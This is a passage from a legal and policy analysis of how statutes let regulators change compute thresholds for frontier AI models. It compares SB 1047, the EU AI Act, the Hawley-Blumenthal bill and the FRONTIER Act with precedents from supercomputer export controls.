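| Who changes the threshold | A federal administrator | The Government Operations Agency | The European Commission |
| What they may change | Any of the bill's technical thresholds, including those for chips and computing clusters | The compute figures for training and fine-tuning | The compute threshold, along with benchmarks and indicators |
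| Direction | Either | Either | Either |
| Standard | Continued protection against major security risks | Models that pose a significant risk of critical harm | Thresholds that reflect the state of the art |
| Floor that the regulator cannot change | None | $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning | None |
| Who can stop a change | The courts | The Board of Frontier Models, or the courts | Parliament, the Council, or the courts |

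The Center's bill gave its administrator "full power to promulgate rules", expressly including rules to modify the technical thresholds so that they stayed protective despite developments such as more efficient algorithms. That was the only example the bill named, and it is mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which would tighten the rules. The administrator had to use notice and comment, and a court could have reviewed the reasons for a change. But a record showing that compute needs had fallen would easily have met the court's standard. The Center regarded the clause as a strength and cited it against critics who thought the bill would freeze its thresholds.

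The explicit wording would also have helped the administrator defend a rule change in court. After *Loper Bright*, a developer's challenge is more likely to succeed when the statute leaves the agency's authority unclear, and this bill left little doubt. The administrator could also have changed the definition of a "high-compute AI developer", which would have allowed the rules to reach new companies as well as new models.

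### How SB 1047 protected cheaper models

Successive versions of SB 1047 dealt with the problem of an ageing threshold in different ways. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test would have extended the law to models trained with less compute as training became more efficient, without any action by a regulator. But developers would have had to predict how an unfinished model would compare with the models of 2024.

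The Assembly replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test, measured at average cloud prices. The final text moved the power to reset the compute threshold from the Frontier Model Division to the Government Operations Agency, which would have used it every year. The agency still could not have changed the cost test, which was adjusted only for inflation. In a June 2024 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had used the fixed figure to reassure critics.

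The protection was real. If T is the compute threshold and p is the price of one operation, the bill would have covered a model only if its training compute C satisfied

C > T and C > $100 million ÷ p

At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million cost test. The agency could not have covered any model below that level, even by lowering T to zero. The Institute put the cost of 10^26 operations above $100 million at the time, in which case lowering T could have extended coverage slightly. That would have become harder as computing became cheaper. If prices halved from Heim and Koessler's estimate, the cost test would exclude every model below 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

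This was a loss for safety advocates. DeepSeek-V3's main training run, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would have cost a little over $2 million at the same prices. If a model that cheap proved dangerous, the agency could not have covered it by setting any compute threshold. As the Institute notes, the focus shifted between the May and final versions from guarding against covering too few models to guarding against covering too many.

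The bill also limited how the agency could use its power. The agency had to consider the compute used for models already identified as reasonably likely to enable critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. Its regulations then needed the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had one seat for the open-source community and one for industry. Members could not hold a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Neither of these two members could block a regulation alone, but each could vote on it, which people who submit comments in an ordinary rulemaking cannot do. If the agency missed its deadline, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in place.

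A drafter can easily misjudge whether changing a threshold will loosen or tighten the rules, and the fine-tuning threshold is a good example. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have made a new covered model and become its developer. Some smaller modifications counted as derivatives of the original, and the original developer's safety plan had to address the risks of derivatives. Raising the threshold would have freed some people who modify models from a developer's duties, but it could have made the original open-weight developer responsible for more of their work.

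Arnold and Bernardo later wrote that the final draft had no updating mechanism apart from the inflation adjustment. But the enrolled text, which Governor Newsom vetoed, does let the agency update the compute figures. Nobody used that power, so there is no evidence of how California officials would have behaved.

### Delegated acts in the European Union

Under Article 51, a model above the EU threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The article's third paragraph empowers the Commission to amend the threshold, and mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as possible reasons. Because the wording is "shall adopt", the Commission has a duty as well as a power, but it judges when a change is necessary.

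Heim and Koessler find this guidance incomplete and partly confused. Cheaper hardware means that more companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but it does not make such a model more dangerous, so it is a reason to raise the threshold to limit the burden. The paragraph also omits improvements in understanding which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them.

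The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities may also support a higher number. It refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. If leading developers keep using more compute, a threshold based on their models should rise. But a model that came close to the leading ones with 3 × 10^24 operations would be evidence for lowering it. The Commission could probably find support in the text for either change.

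Article 97 sets the conditions for using the power. As enacted in 2024, it works like this:

- The Commission has the power for five years from August 1, 2024. The power then renews automatically for further periods of five years unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, opposes the renewal.
- Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback, but Article 97 does not require this.
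- After adoption, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects.
- Either institution can revoke the power at any time, though this does not cancel acts already in force.

The right to object is hard to use because a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council votes to object. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. In July 2022, Parliament voted on a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. It was one of the most controversial delegated acts the Commission had ever adopted, but only 278 members voted to object, while 328 voted against. Objecting required 353 votes, a majority of Parliament's members at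 the time. A change to a compute threshold would attract far less attention, so open-weight developers could not count on Parliament to block one.

The EU courts can annul a delegated act, but on a technical question they mostly look for manifest errors. The EU treaties also forbid the Commission from changing the "essential elements" of a law by delegated act. A tenfold change in a number that the Act directs the Commission to amend would probably pass both tests. Developers in the EU have one advantage over those in the US, because Article 97 has no equivalent of the good-cause exception.

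So far, the Commission has faced pressure to use this power, mostly to loosen the rules. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that France asked in January 2025 for an updated threshold by that August, when the duties began to apply. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, amended the AI Act and gave the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts on other subjects. Article 51 still contained the 10^25 figure in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used its power to change it by late 2026.

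The Commission has had this power for more than two years and has neither raised nor lowered the number, even though large member states have asked it to act. This is only one case, but it suggests that open-weight developers may be worrying about the less likely failure.

The Commission can tighten the rules without a delegated act by designating a single model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on criteria that include its number of users, training data and benchmark performance. When a developer above the threshold contests its classification, officials will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would therefore make it harder for a developer at 8 × 10^24 to contest classification, because its model would be at eight times the threshold instead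 of below it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, delegates even more. It imposes safety duties on AI systems above a compute threshold but leaves the figure to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The government can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so a Korean developer has less protection from a change in the threshold than one in the EU, where legislators can at least object.

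### Whether a power to update is a power to lower

Judging by the texts, the open-weight objection is correct. Each of these regulators could lower a compute threshold as well as raise it, and only SB 1047 had a cost floor that kept a lower threshold from reaching cheaper models. The usual reply is that criteria, procedure and courts limit this power.

Arnold and Bernardo make the best version of that reply. They understand the fear of overreach and suggest several safeguards, including reviews on a predictable schedule, listed criteria, adequate notice and a purpose clause, which is a sentence in the statute that marks the outer limit of any update. Their example clause would let a regulator extend the law only to the most advanced models in at least one domain, or to models that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. An agency that tried to use a law about biological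 weapons to regulate ordinary chatbots would lose in court.

These limits work well against a careless or politically motivated agency, but much less well against one with good evidence. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and two years later a developer is about to release an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25. Tests suggest it is as capable of helping with a biological attack as the models that first crossed the threshold. The agency proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25, publishes the tests, answers the comments and waits 60 days. It has met the purpose clause, and a court would very probably uphold the rule. Risk-based criteria would practically require the agency to act.

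Safety advocates would see this as the system working as intended. But a developer cannot tell from today's statute whether a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations will be exempt in two years. Good procedure makes a change more likely to be justified, but a developer deciding whether to begin a training run also needs to know how large the change could be.

A legislature could give developers some of that certainty without freezing the number. It could let the regulator choose any threshold between, say, 3 × 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and require new legislation to go outside that range. Developers would then know that the regulator could extend the rules to a developer at 5 × 10^25 operations but not to one at 2 × 10^25. A transitional clause could protect training already under way. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, goes further and lets the regulator raise the number but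 not lower it.

The lower limit would go out of date like any other number in a statute. With compute needs halving every eight months, in about 14 months a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 3 × 10^25. The regulator could then no longer cover every model with that capability and would have to go back to the legislature.

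## Requiring the legislature to approve each change

A legislature can have an agency study new models and propose thresholds, but give a proposal no legal force until legislators vote for it. This takes less effort than writing a new statute, because legislators receive a finished rule with the evidence for it and only have to approve or reject it. The proposal is also harder to overlook than one of California's advisory reports, because the agency is asking for a specific vote. This arrangement appeals to open-weight developers because no official can lower the threshold alone, however good the evidence.

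### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has this design. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2025, but it has not become law. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by rule, but the new definition takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law.

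The approval requirement applies to both lowering and raising the threshold. The Secretary would need Congress's approval to lower it to 10^25, or to raise it to 10^27 because too many harmless models had crossed it. The Secretary could also propose replacing compute with another metric, such as a capability test, but Congress would have to approve that too.

The definition determines which developers must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine is at least $1 million a day. Deployment expressly includes releasing an open-source system. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated with the tests could still publish its weights whatever the results. The duties also fall on anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system,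 which could include people who fine-tune a downloaded model. California's SB 53 appears to leave those people out.

Congress must approve any change to the 10^26 threshold, but the bill leaves open what counts toward it. The bill describes computing power as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models, so the Department could try to count more than training without asking Congress.

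The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, so on this point developers benefit if Congress does nothing. Seven years is still a long time to keep the same compute threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, one that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes would take about 7 × 10^22 when the programme expires. The Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, so legislators would at least hear regularly that the definition was becoming outdated.

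MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, welcomes the bill in its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a way to build understanding before acting. It criticizes gaps such as the lack of any disclosure before training begins, but does not criticize the requirement that Congress approve a new definition.

### Approval and disapproval

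Politicians often promise that the legislature will "review" regulations, which can mean either of two opposite rules. Under an approval rule, an agency's change takes effect only if the legislature approves it, while under a disapproval rule, the change stands unless the legislature rejects it. Legislatures take no action on most matters, so a change will usually fail under an approval rule and stand under a disapproval rule.

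Suppose a US agency wants to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and the President agrees. Under an approval rule, supporters need a majority in the House and normally 60 of the 100 senators, the number required to end debate. Forty-one senators can therefore keep the threshold where it is. Under a disapproval rule, opponents have to pass a resolution, which the President will veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Open-weight developers who have 45 senators on their side could therefore block the change only under the approval rule.

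Congress could once block executive decisions more easily, through "legislative vetoes" in some 200 statutory provisions, many of which let a single house cancel an official's decision. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the United States, and the House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision, as the immigration statute permitted. The Court held by seven votes to two that the House could not do this alone, because an act that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the President. Justice Byron White, dissenting, warned that Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed statutes and surrendering its lawmaking role to agencies.

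*Chadha* rules out a federal version of the EU's right of objection, which either Parliament or the Council can use alone. The Hawley-Blumenthal approval requirement avoids this problem because the approving resolution would be a law. Congress may also require officials to report a change and wait before it takes effect, so that Congress has time to pass a law against it.

### The Congressional Review Act and REINS

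The Congressional Review Act of 1996 sets out the general procedure for Congress to disapprove federal regulations. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, and for a limited time the Senate can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, without the usual 60 votes. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void. Harvard EELP's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* adds that the agency may not issue another rule "in substantially the same form" and that courts may not review Congress's actions.

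Congress has used the Act to overturn 43 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in the Congress that began in 2025. Agencies have issued roughly 100,000 rules since 1996. Each group of reversals followed a change of party in the White House. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains that presidents almost never sign a resolution against their own administration's rule. The Act works mainly when a new president and a friendly Congress want to undo what the last administration did in its final months. In 2025 the fast procedure covered rules from as far back as mid-August 2024.

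Congress would therefore be unlikely to overturn an agency's decision to lower a compute threshold in the second year of a president's term. The Act's protection may be especially weak for the next two years. As the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes, Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress, but they would need President Trump's signature to overturn his own agencies' rules. The Act doesn't apply to a threshold that a president sets personally, as President Biden did in his 2023 executive order.

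The ban on similar rules also works poorly for a threshold that is supposed to change often. If Congress struck down a cut to 10^25, the agency would not know whether it could try 3 × 10^25 a year later. Developers might welcome that uncertainty, but they would face the same problem if Congress struck down an increase.

Under the REINS Act, formally the *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025*, major rules would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving them. Major rules include those with an effect on the economy of $100 million a year or more. The House passed an earlier version of the bill in 2023 by 221 votes to 210, but the current version had not left committee by June 2026. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labour unions, objects that the bill would let politics replace scientific judgment and that Congress can already block rules.

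REINS might not cover a change to an AI threshold. If crossing the threshold meant only writing a short transparency report, lowering it would probably cost far less than $100 million a year. The Hawley-Blumenthal approval requirement applies whatever the cost. However, that bill lacks the expedited voting procedures and 90-day emergency exception that PolicyRisk's summary of REINS, *HR142*, lists.

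### The threshold for computer exports

The closest precedent for congressional control of a compute threshold is the US limit on supercomputer exports, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) says the Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the department created a special tier for about 50 sensitive countries, including China, Russia and India. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS there, or above 2,000 if the buyer was military.

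Congress acted after a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules. The defence authorisation act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

The President could change the 2,000 figure, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months. The law required each report to cover the extent to which other countries could supply such computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*). Congress did not have to approve the change. In October 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

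| Date of announcement | New notification level (MTOPS) | Required wait |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Six months |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | Six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Six months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 60 days |

The level rose 95-fold in just over four years and still lagged behind the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that single chips from Motorola and AMD already exceeded 2,000 MTOPS that autumn, while the 6,500 level would not take effect until January. The levels announced in July 1999 roughly matched the ordinary four- or eight-processor computers that manufacturers expected to sell by July 2000, so they would be nearly out of date within months of taking effect.

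The waiting period applied only to the notification level, so the President could raise the ordinary licensing level at once. In August 2000 he raised both to 28,000 MTOPS. Exporters immediately stopped needing licences for machines between the old and new limits, but they still had to notify the government of any sale above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001.

The controls would have been ineffective even with a faster procedure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called them ineffective because buyers could link cheap, uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The government did not replace MTOPS until February 2006, when it set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

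The duty to justify each change didn't work well either. The President's 1999 report left out the required assessment of national security and discussed the computer industry's economic importance instead. The two reports sent in 2000 covered only some of the military uses. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report for the 2006 change again fell short on all three requirements. The report didn't mention, for example, that 28 of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed only under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that a complete analysis was impractical.

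These changes took effect despite the poor reports, because Congress would have had to pass a law to stop them. Under an approval rule, an agency would have had to persuade legislators to vote for a change despite a weak report. But Congress would also have had to pass five resolutions in two and a half years just to keep up with advances in ordinary computers.

All of these changes loosened the controls, so the precedent is better evidence about loosening them than about tightening them. A delay in lowering an AI threshold would suit open-weight developers and worry safety advocates.

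### Whether Congress would vote

Congress passes few laws. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, the second-lowest total at that stage in four decades. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for a vote on the Secretary's proposal and provides no way to bypass a committee that ignores it. Requiring approval would reassure open-weight developers almost as much as a fixed number would, and safety advocates would have almost as much trouble getting the threshold changed.

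Some evidence suggests that Congress is not completely paralysed. Of the 121 laws, 23 disapproved regulations. A Congress that struggled with ordinary legislation could still pass narrow measures when it had a fast procedure and needed only a simple majority. Those votes were unusually easy, though, because the majority party was mostly cancelling its opponents' work. Congress also amended the computer export law in 1998, 1999 and 2000, each time through the annual defence bill. It can adjust a technical rule when a must-pass bill can carry the change.

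Several states already require legislators to ratify costly regulations. Florida has done so since 2010 for rules that cost more than $1 million over five years, and Wisconsin has a similar law with a limit of $10 million over two years. In September 2017, residents of a Florida nursing home died after Hurricane Irma knocked out its air conditioning. State agencies issued emergency rules on backup power within days, and the legislature ratified permanent ones the following March. Six months is quick for a legislature, and the deaths had put it under great public pressure. An agency asking to lower an AI threshold would often be worried about models that had not yet hurt anyone, so it might wait much longer for approval.

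Waiting is particularly risky with open-weight models because, as with notice and comment, developers could publish the weights before the lower threshold took effect. A guaranteed vote within, say, 60 days would shorten the wait, and a simple-majority rule would stop 41 senators from blocking the change. An emergency power like the one in REINS could remove the wait by letting the agency apply the lower threshold for 90 days while Congress decided. If Congress then refused, the developer could still release the model after a three-month delay. With these additions, the bill would give open-weight developers less certainty than it does as written, but still much more than ordinary rulemaking does.

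Requiring legislative approval could also hurt developers who need the threshold to rise. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the computer export controls because they no longer had a meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House rejected an attempt to repeal the law's requirements by 217 to 207. In June 2017, nearly 20 years after Congress passed the law, President Trump was still delegating the job of writing the reports it required.

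## Allowing the regulator only to raise the number

The computer export controls show that involving Congress in every change delays even changes that only free companies from the rules. A legislature can avoid that delay by letting an official raise a compute threshold by regulation but requiring a new statute to lower it. Open-weight developers would still be protected from a regulator lowering the threshold, and they could get relief faster if it started to cover ordinary models.

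### The FRONTIER Act's threshold clause

The main example of a power only to raise the number is section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with four cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

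The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and companies with enough revenue and AI spending would have heavier duties. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would control the thresholds under these rules:

- The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending figures, using notice and comment.
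- Each threshold must be at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision with its basis.
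- An increase takes effect at least 180 days after final publication, and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

If evidence in 2028 showed that models trained with up to 3 × 10^26 operations are harmless, the Under Secretary could exempt them by regulation. But if it showed that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

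### An instruction the official cannot fully carry out

The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If compute needs halve every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take about 1.3 × 10^25 by the first two-year review.

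Let T be the current threshold and R the lowest training compute at which models present catastrophic risk. The bill's standard points to a new threshold of R, but the power to increase allows only

new threshold = max(T, R)

Whenever R is below T, the threshold stays where it is, however large the gap.

A court would probably reject an Under Secretary's argument that the duty to set each threshold at the best level includes a power to lower it. The word "increase" is hardly ambiguous, and after *UARG* a court would likely treat the standard as a guide to using the power to raise thresholds rather than as a second, wider power.

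The efficiency factor would have a purpose if it were read as a reason to limit increases. Suppose many ordinary developers have passed 10^26 operations and the Under Secretary is considering raising the threshold to 10^27. Evidence that efficiently trained models become dangerous at 3 × 10^26 would be a reason to raise it only to that level. This reading makes the text coherent, but it doesn't help with dangerous models already below the threshold.

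The two-year review has the same gap. An Under Secretary who thought the threshold was ten times too high could publish only a finding that no increase was warranted. Congress could require the Under Secretary to report when a decrease was warranted too. Open-weight developers would lose little, since only Congress could act on the report. Legislators would at least know that the law did not cover some dangerous models.

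The clause may also cite the wrong sections. It requires the Under Secretary to consider the effect of a change on companies "subject to sections 5 and 6", but section 5 applies only to the largest companies, and section 6 only explains how the duties of different tiers add up. The reporting duties that a small open-weight developer would face are in section 4, so the drafters may have meant sections 4 and 5. As written, the Under Secretary does not have to consider the effect on small developers.

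### The case for an upward-only power

Under the FRONTIER Act, an open-weight developer that trains its models with 5 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer only if Congress passed a new law or the developer more than doubled its training compute. Under ordinary rulemaking, the regulator could also lower the threshold enough to cover that developer. Allowing only increases would prevent even a careful, well-informed regulator from lowering the threshold, and it would bind every later regulator until Congress changed the statute.

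Letting the regulator raise the threshold also suits the sponsors' stated aim. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". If Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030 is even roughly right, a fixed threshold would eventually cover far more than a handful. The Under Secretary could raise it without waiting for Congress.

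Another argument for letting the regulator only raise the number is that regulators get more blame for a disaster than for needless paperwork, and so may tighten the rules too readily. The evidence for this is weak, since the pressure over the EU threshold and the US computer export controls was mostly to loosen them.

Congress has tried both kinds of power in banking law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and let the Federal Reserve raise that figure for some of the rules but not lower it. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply stricter rules to banks with as little as $100 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had about $209 billion in assets, and the Fed could have applied stricter rules to it than it did. If officials do not use a power to tighten rules before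 something goes wrong, the power helps AI safety advocates less, and open-weight developers may gain less than they expect from denying regulators that power.

The protection is also incomplete, because the bill counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" toward the 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary writes the criteria for "substantial". A broad definition could put a developer over the threshold if it was already just below, but not one at 5 × 10^25 operations unless it did much more training.

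### The case against

One objection to an upward-only power is that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold when ordinary companies grow past it, but could not lower it when more efficient training makes smaller models dangerous. An open-weight developer could release such a model before Congress acted.

An upward-only power may also weaken the pressure on Congress to fix the law. If the statute fixes the number, companies that want it raised have to ask Congress for new legislation, and safety advocates can demand something in return, such as a capability threshold for efficient models. Companies have no reason to bargain if the regulator can raise the number for them.

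The bill sets no upper limit on increases. An Under Secretary who disliked the law could propose a threshold of 10^28 operations, about $7 billion of computing at Heim and Koessler's rates, which would exempt nearly every developer. A court could strike that down for ignoring the duty to include models that present catastrophic risk, but only if someone can sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury. The Supreme Court explained in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that this is much harder to show for people the government action does not regulate. Judicial review is therefore a weaker check on increases, the only changes the bill allows, than it would be on decreases. A developer that a lower threshold brought under the law could easily show an injury. A safety group objecting to a higher threshold might not be able to, although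 a rival company that remained covered might.

It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase. Suppose the threshold goes up to 10^27 in 2028, and a year later a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations turns out to be dangerous. The Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking to include repealing a rule, so the Under Secretary could claim the power to repeal the increase and return to 10^26. Developers would reply that this repeal is a prohibited decrease. If they are right, a cautious official might refuse to raise the threshold at all, which would hurt the developers who need it to rise. A better clause would let the official undo an increase but never go below the number Congress chose. Developers under 10^26 would keep the same protection, and officials would be less reluctant to raise the threshold.

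*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds and predicts that the new office will be "unprepared" and "underpowered". Such an office might struggle to judge which models are dangerous. Open-weight developers could take this as another reason to let it only raise the thresholds, so that its mistakes could not bring more models under regulation. Safety advocates would worry that those mistakes could exempt dangerous models.

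### Whether other powers fill the gap

Supporters can reply that the threshold is not the government's only tool. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But this power covers only a frontier developer's frontier models, and the bill defines both terms by the compute threshold. It would not cover a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and each increase in the threshold would exclude more models.

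Independent verification has the same limit. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports the bill, says of AI rules that "freezing them in place won't work" and puts his hopes in competing private verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes. The bill requires only very large frontier developers to hire a verifier, so a small company with an efficient model would not need one.

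For most purposes, tightening would have depended on Congress alone, because the July bill would have made it difficult for states to set lower thresholds of their own. It barred them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, independent audits or incident reporting. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, explains that states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. A state could perhaps have argued that a model below the federal threshold was not "frontier AI", but it would have risked a lawsuit.

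### The June draft and the November revision

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, says the bill contains the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight and was introduced seven weeks later. According to ArcaMax, the draft applied its heavier duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the same test as in California's SB 53. The July bill replaced that test with a combination of revenue and AI spending over three years, and allowed the Under Secretary to raise those figures but not lower them.

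The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. After that, states could have regulated smaller models themselves, which would have limited how long an outdated federal threshold mattered.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary of the new version on November 19, with the full text to follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte, the original bill's Republican co-author, is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined it. The paper does not discuss the threshold clause, and it remains uncertain whether the upward-only power survived. Developers have reason not to count on it, given how much else about the bill has changed.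 If the clause did survive, the change on state laws would make it less risky for safety advocates and less valuable to open-weight developers, because a state could set a lower threshold.

### Delayed effect

A delay before a new threshold takes effect normally protects companies from sudden burdens. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay applies to a power that can only remove burdens, so it mostly postpones relief. If the Under Secretary published an increase from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations on March 1, the increase could not take effect until August 28. A developer that released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in June would still have to publish a transparency report. The six-month wait in the computer export law had the same effect.

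Applying an increase only to later obligations makes more sense. A developer that failed to report a serious incident in May would still face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, even if a higher threshold exempted it in August. Companies therefore could not break the rules and rely on a friendly official to excuse them later by raising the threshold.

Both protections would be more useful if Congress attached them to a statute that lowered the threshold. A developer two months into a four-month training run could finish it within the 180 days and publish the weights before the new duties began. Safety advocates would object because a developer with a dangerous model could do the same.

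### Exempting models already released

Applying new rules only to later obligations would not fully exempt a model that is already public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer newly covered by a lower threshold would not need a transparency report for an old release, but it might still have to report new incidents involving that model. It would need a transparency report if it later published the weights of a model it had kept closed, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. An open-weight developer would be free of continuing duties only with an express exemption for released models, which section 3(f) does not contain.

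The EU AI Act gives older models extra time instead. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This extension is tied to when the Act's duties began, so it would not help a developer whose model came under the rules because the Commission later lowered the threshold. A legislature could solve this by tying the extension to the date of each threshold change.

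An exemption also needs a rule about when it ends. The Clean Air Act exempts many existing factories and power plants from its strictest standards until their owners substantially modify them, which gave companies a reason to keep old plants running. An AI developer could keep improving an exempt model rather than release a new one. Limiting the exemption to the exact weights already published would prevent this, and would still free the developer from duties it could not carry out on other people's copies.

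If the exemption covered every model released before a lower threshold took effect, it would encourage developers to rush to release models, just as advance notice of a new rule does. Congress could instead exempt only models released before the bill to lower the threshold was introduced. Some developers might then have to comply with a law passed after they released a model, but only if they released it after the bill had given public warning of the change.

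## Requiring proof before the rules are tightened

An upward-only power stops a regulator from lowering the threshold, however strong the evidence for doing so. A legislature can instead let the regulator lower it, but only after it proves that the current threshold leaves out dangerous models. This would give open-weight developers some protection from arbitrary changes, though not from well-supported ones. The strength of that protection depends on what the regulator must prove and how strong its evidence must be.

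### What a statute can require

A legislature can use any of these requirements, or several together:

- A written finding. The regulator has to state a specific conclusion, such as that some models below the threshold present a significant risk of mass casualties. If the finding is missing, a court can strike down the change without judging the science.
- A standard of proof. The regulator might need only a "reasonable basis" for its finding, or might have to show that the finding is more likely true than false. Courts have standards of their own for reviewing the evidence. Under the "substantial evidence" test, they ask whether a reasonable person could accept it as adequate, even if someone else might draw the opposite conclusion.
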